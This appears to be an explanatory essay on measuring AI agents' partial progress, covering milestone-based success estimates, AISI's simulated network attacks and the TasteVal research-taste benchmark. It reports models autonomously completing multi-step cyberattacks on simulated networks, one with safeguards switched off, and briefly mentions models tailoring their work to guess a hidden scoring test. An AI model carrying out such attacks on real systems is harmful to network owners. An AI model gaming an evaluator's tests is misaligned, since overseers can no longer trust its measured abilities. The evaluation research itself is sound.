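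| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 3 | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Fix a program and use its output | 2 | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 3 | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Work out how long a runner would take to reach the Moon | 2 | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 2 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Both methods underestimated success on every task. The milestone estimates were too low by 14 percentage points on average, and for seven tasks the measured rate fell outside the estimate's margin of error.

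The multiplication itself worked well. When Højmark and colleagues counted a full attempt as successful only if the agent also submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order, just one estimate missed by more than its margin. The errors arose because agents could get the right answer without passing every milestone. In the folder task, the agent gave the right final answer in 79 of 100 attempts but passed all the milestones in order in only 46. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose steps depended on one another, and they expect larger errors in work such as fixing a big program, where a person or agent could sensibly start in several places.

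Expert best-of-N did worse because it counts at least one bit per step, even if the agent needs no help. In the doubling task, eight first choices in a row give an estimate of ½⁸, or 0.4%, as in the table. Højmark and colleagues also showed that changing how bits are converted to probabilities could not solve this. Adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds another bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough trivial steps, the easy task would have as many bits as a hard one.

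An early signal can be useful if it ranks cases correctly, even if its estimated success rates are wrong. The milestone estimates ranked the ten tasks almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.95), while the expert estimates had little relation to the measured rates. This is encouraging for milestones, but the ranking compares different tasks, four attempted by GPT-3.5 and six by GPT-4o, rather than successive versions of an agent on the same task. Only the last task in the table was nearly as hard as those the methods were meant for, and the milestone estimate for that task was about 30 times too low.

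Højmark and colleagues proposed borrowing better methods from the statistics of rare events. Several later evaluations report partial progress alongside full success, without converting one into the other. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks in realistic workspaces, reports both the share of tasks where the agent passed every checklist item and the average share of items passed.

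### Steps completed before the first full cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also counted steps in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22. It was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, AISI's chart shows older models such as GPT-4o making little progress after an early stage.

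The number of steps completed therefore rose before the number of completed attacks. Until April every model scored zero for full completion, although Opus 4.6 usually got about halfway. But the averages did not indicate how soon a full completion would follow. If Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22, the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6 managed, so most of the increase in the average came from the three full completions.

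Getting stuck was also a poor guide to the model's abilities. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

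Another test showed that a model can seem to lack a skill because it rarely reaches the stage that requires it. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing something obtained earlier in an attack because it usually failed to obtain it. The test therefore provided little evidence about whether the model could have reused it.

The number of steps an agent completes also depends on how much text it may process before the test ends. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found that larger limits improved scores in several fields, and that newer models could reach higher scores when the limit was large. Small limits can therefore understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. An evaluator who kept using a limit that suited GPT-4o might wrongly conclude that progress had levelled off.

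### Whether sudden jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some abilities appear to arrive suddenly only because of how researchers score them. For example, a model that adds large numbers might earn a point only if all five digits of the answer are right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

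Højmark and colleagues accept this explanation for agents, whose errors can accumulate over many steps, as in the ten-step calculation in the first section. But although all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, some jumps may have other causes. Progress can also be uneven on a graded scale. For example, AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded both trends.

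Performance jumped more sharply on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, one of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also notes that the model had its safeguards switched off, faced no security team and had a head start because of a set-up mistake.

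Other tests of two of these models suggest that the jump came partly from scoring success on a single network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on many tasks of varying difficulty. Average success on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On attacks against real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the most difficult. These are large improvements, but testing GPT-5.6 Sol on this range of tasks would already have shown that its ability was well above zero.

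### Tasks without a known route

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that AISI had not planted a way into Zero Energy, so the models found routes that its builders had not intended. This makes partial progress harder to score, because nobody can confidently list the stages of a route before someone has found it.

Measuring partial progress doesn't require a theory of what makes an expert, but the list of stages usually describes how its author would do the task. An agent that takes another route may get no credit until it succeeds. Its score would then understate its ability, much as judging Deep Blue by its resemblance to grandmasters would have underrated it.

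Defining stages by what the agent achieves reduces this risk. For example, "the agent has an administrator's password" counts any way of getting one, while "the agent guesses passwords" counts only one method. Even the first definition excludes an agent that gains control of the network without a password. An evaluator who finds that agents often succeed without passing a stage, as Højmark and colleagues did, should stop treating that stage as necessary.

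### When good parts do not make a whole

Agents can do well on most parts of a task and still almost never complete it. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes a set of research tasks in which an agent must find data, run experiments, analyse the results and write a report. Agents completed up to about 70% of the steps on average, but the two best completed 3% of whole tasks, and the others completed none.

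The ten-step arithmetic explains much of this difference. An agent with a 70% chance at each of eight required steps would complete the whole task only 6% of the time. A failed step can also make later ones impossible. For example, an agent that can't load a model can't measure its accuracy or compare it with others.

Sometimes the parts of a task conflict. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan trips of several days under many constraints. A cheaper hotel may bring the trip within budget but put the traveller too far from the next day's train. GPT-4 satisfied individual constraints far more often than it satisfied all of them, and only 0.6% of its final plans succeeded. Agents lost sight of the whole task while pursuing one part, or lost track of which constraints they had already met. Later reasoning models succeeded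 about 10% of the time, and about 65% when outside programs checked and criticised their plans.

Albayaydh and colleagues relate this to the "compositionality gap", the difference between how often a model answers the parts of a question correctly and how often it answers the whole question correctly. Increasing model size alone has not closed this gap. If the connection holds, progress on the parts may poorly predict progress on the whole, because combining the parts is a separate skill.

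A rising average can also hide a weakness that isn't improving. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. They compared statistical models of the answers and found that two separate abilities, whose success probabilities multiply, gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

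Each θ is a model's level of one ability, each b is how much of that ability the question demands, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. The first ability is working out which actions are currently possible and what they would change. The second is working out which situations are reachable and what must happen on the way to the goal. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second.

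If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first ability on a question and a 20% chance at the second, it answers correctly 18% of the time. Raising the first to 99% increases overall success only to about 20%. A partial-progress score that mainly tested the first ability would rise steadily and overpredict the improvement in success. The models in this study had at most 27 billion parameters, so the second ability may be less of an obstacle for leading models. Still, an evaluator should look at the weakest necessary stage as well as the average. An agent that completes three stages 90% of the time but never completes the fourth has an average completion rate of 68% and no chance of success, while one that completes each of the four stages half the time has an average of 50% and succeeds 6% of the time.

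Agents that can do the separate steps of a task do sometimes learn to complete the whole task. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 said that AI could help with many steps of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long one without people. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. By the end of the year, models were completing AISI's simulated attacks on their own.

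### Judging the choice of experiments by what they achieve

Evaluators can also isolate one expert skill and score it by its results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for choosing and interpreting experiments. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Coder is always based on Claude Opus 4.8, so the Researcher's programming ability doesn't affect the score. There are eight AI research problems, and each attempt at one can use up to 40 hours of computation on a single powerful chip.

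Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work with the same Coder, and compared models with the best expert attempt at each problem. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computation the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needed to reach it. A model that takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts matched its final score with about 7% of the computation. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 4.4.

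Two measures of progress can show different trends even when neither is all-or-nothing. The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But their final scores, relative to the experts', doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no significant change of pace.

The two can differ so much because the last improvements to a solution often take the most work. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, and one that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only 11% higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. If efficiency is a leading indicator, final scores should also start to rise faster, but they had not yet done so.

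An evaluator who looked for expert habits would have underrated some of these models. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. They typically changed one thing per experiment. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation, and it often combined several training runs in one experiment. Its multiplier was still about 1.7, with a margin of error that extended slightly below the experts' level. Jaffe and Sherburn regard its neglect of chance variation as a real weakness, so the transcripts may still show where the model could improve.

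Opus 5.0 worked more carefully in some ways when Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep reasoning while it waited for experimental results. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but this could be due to chance. The model also read more widely, so the careful habits may not have caused the increase.

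TasteVal needs no list of stages, because a Researcher can take any route to a better score. But it does need a clear score to aim for, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this too could be chance. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to match its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the final score poorly.
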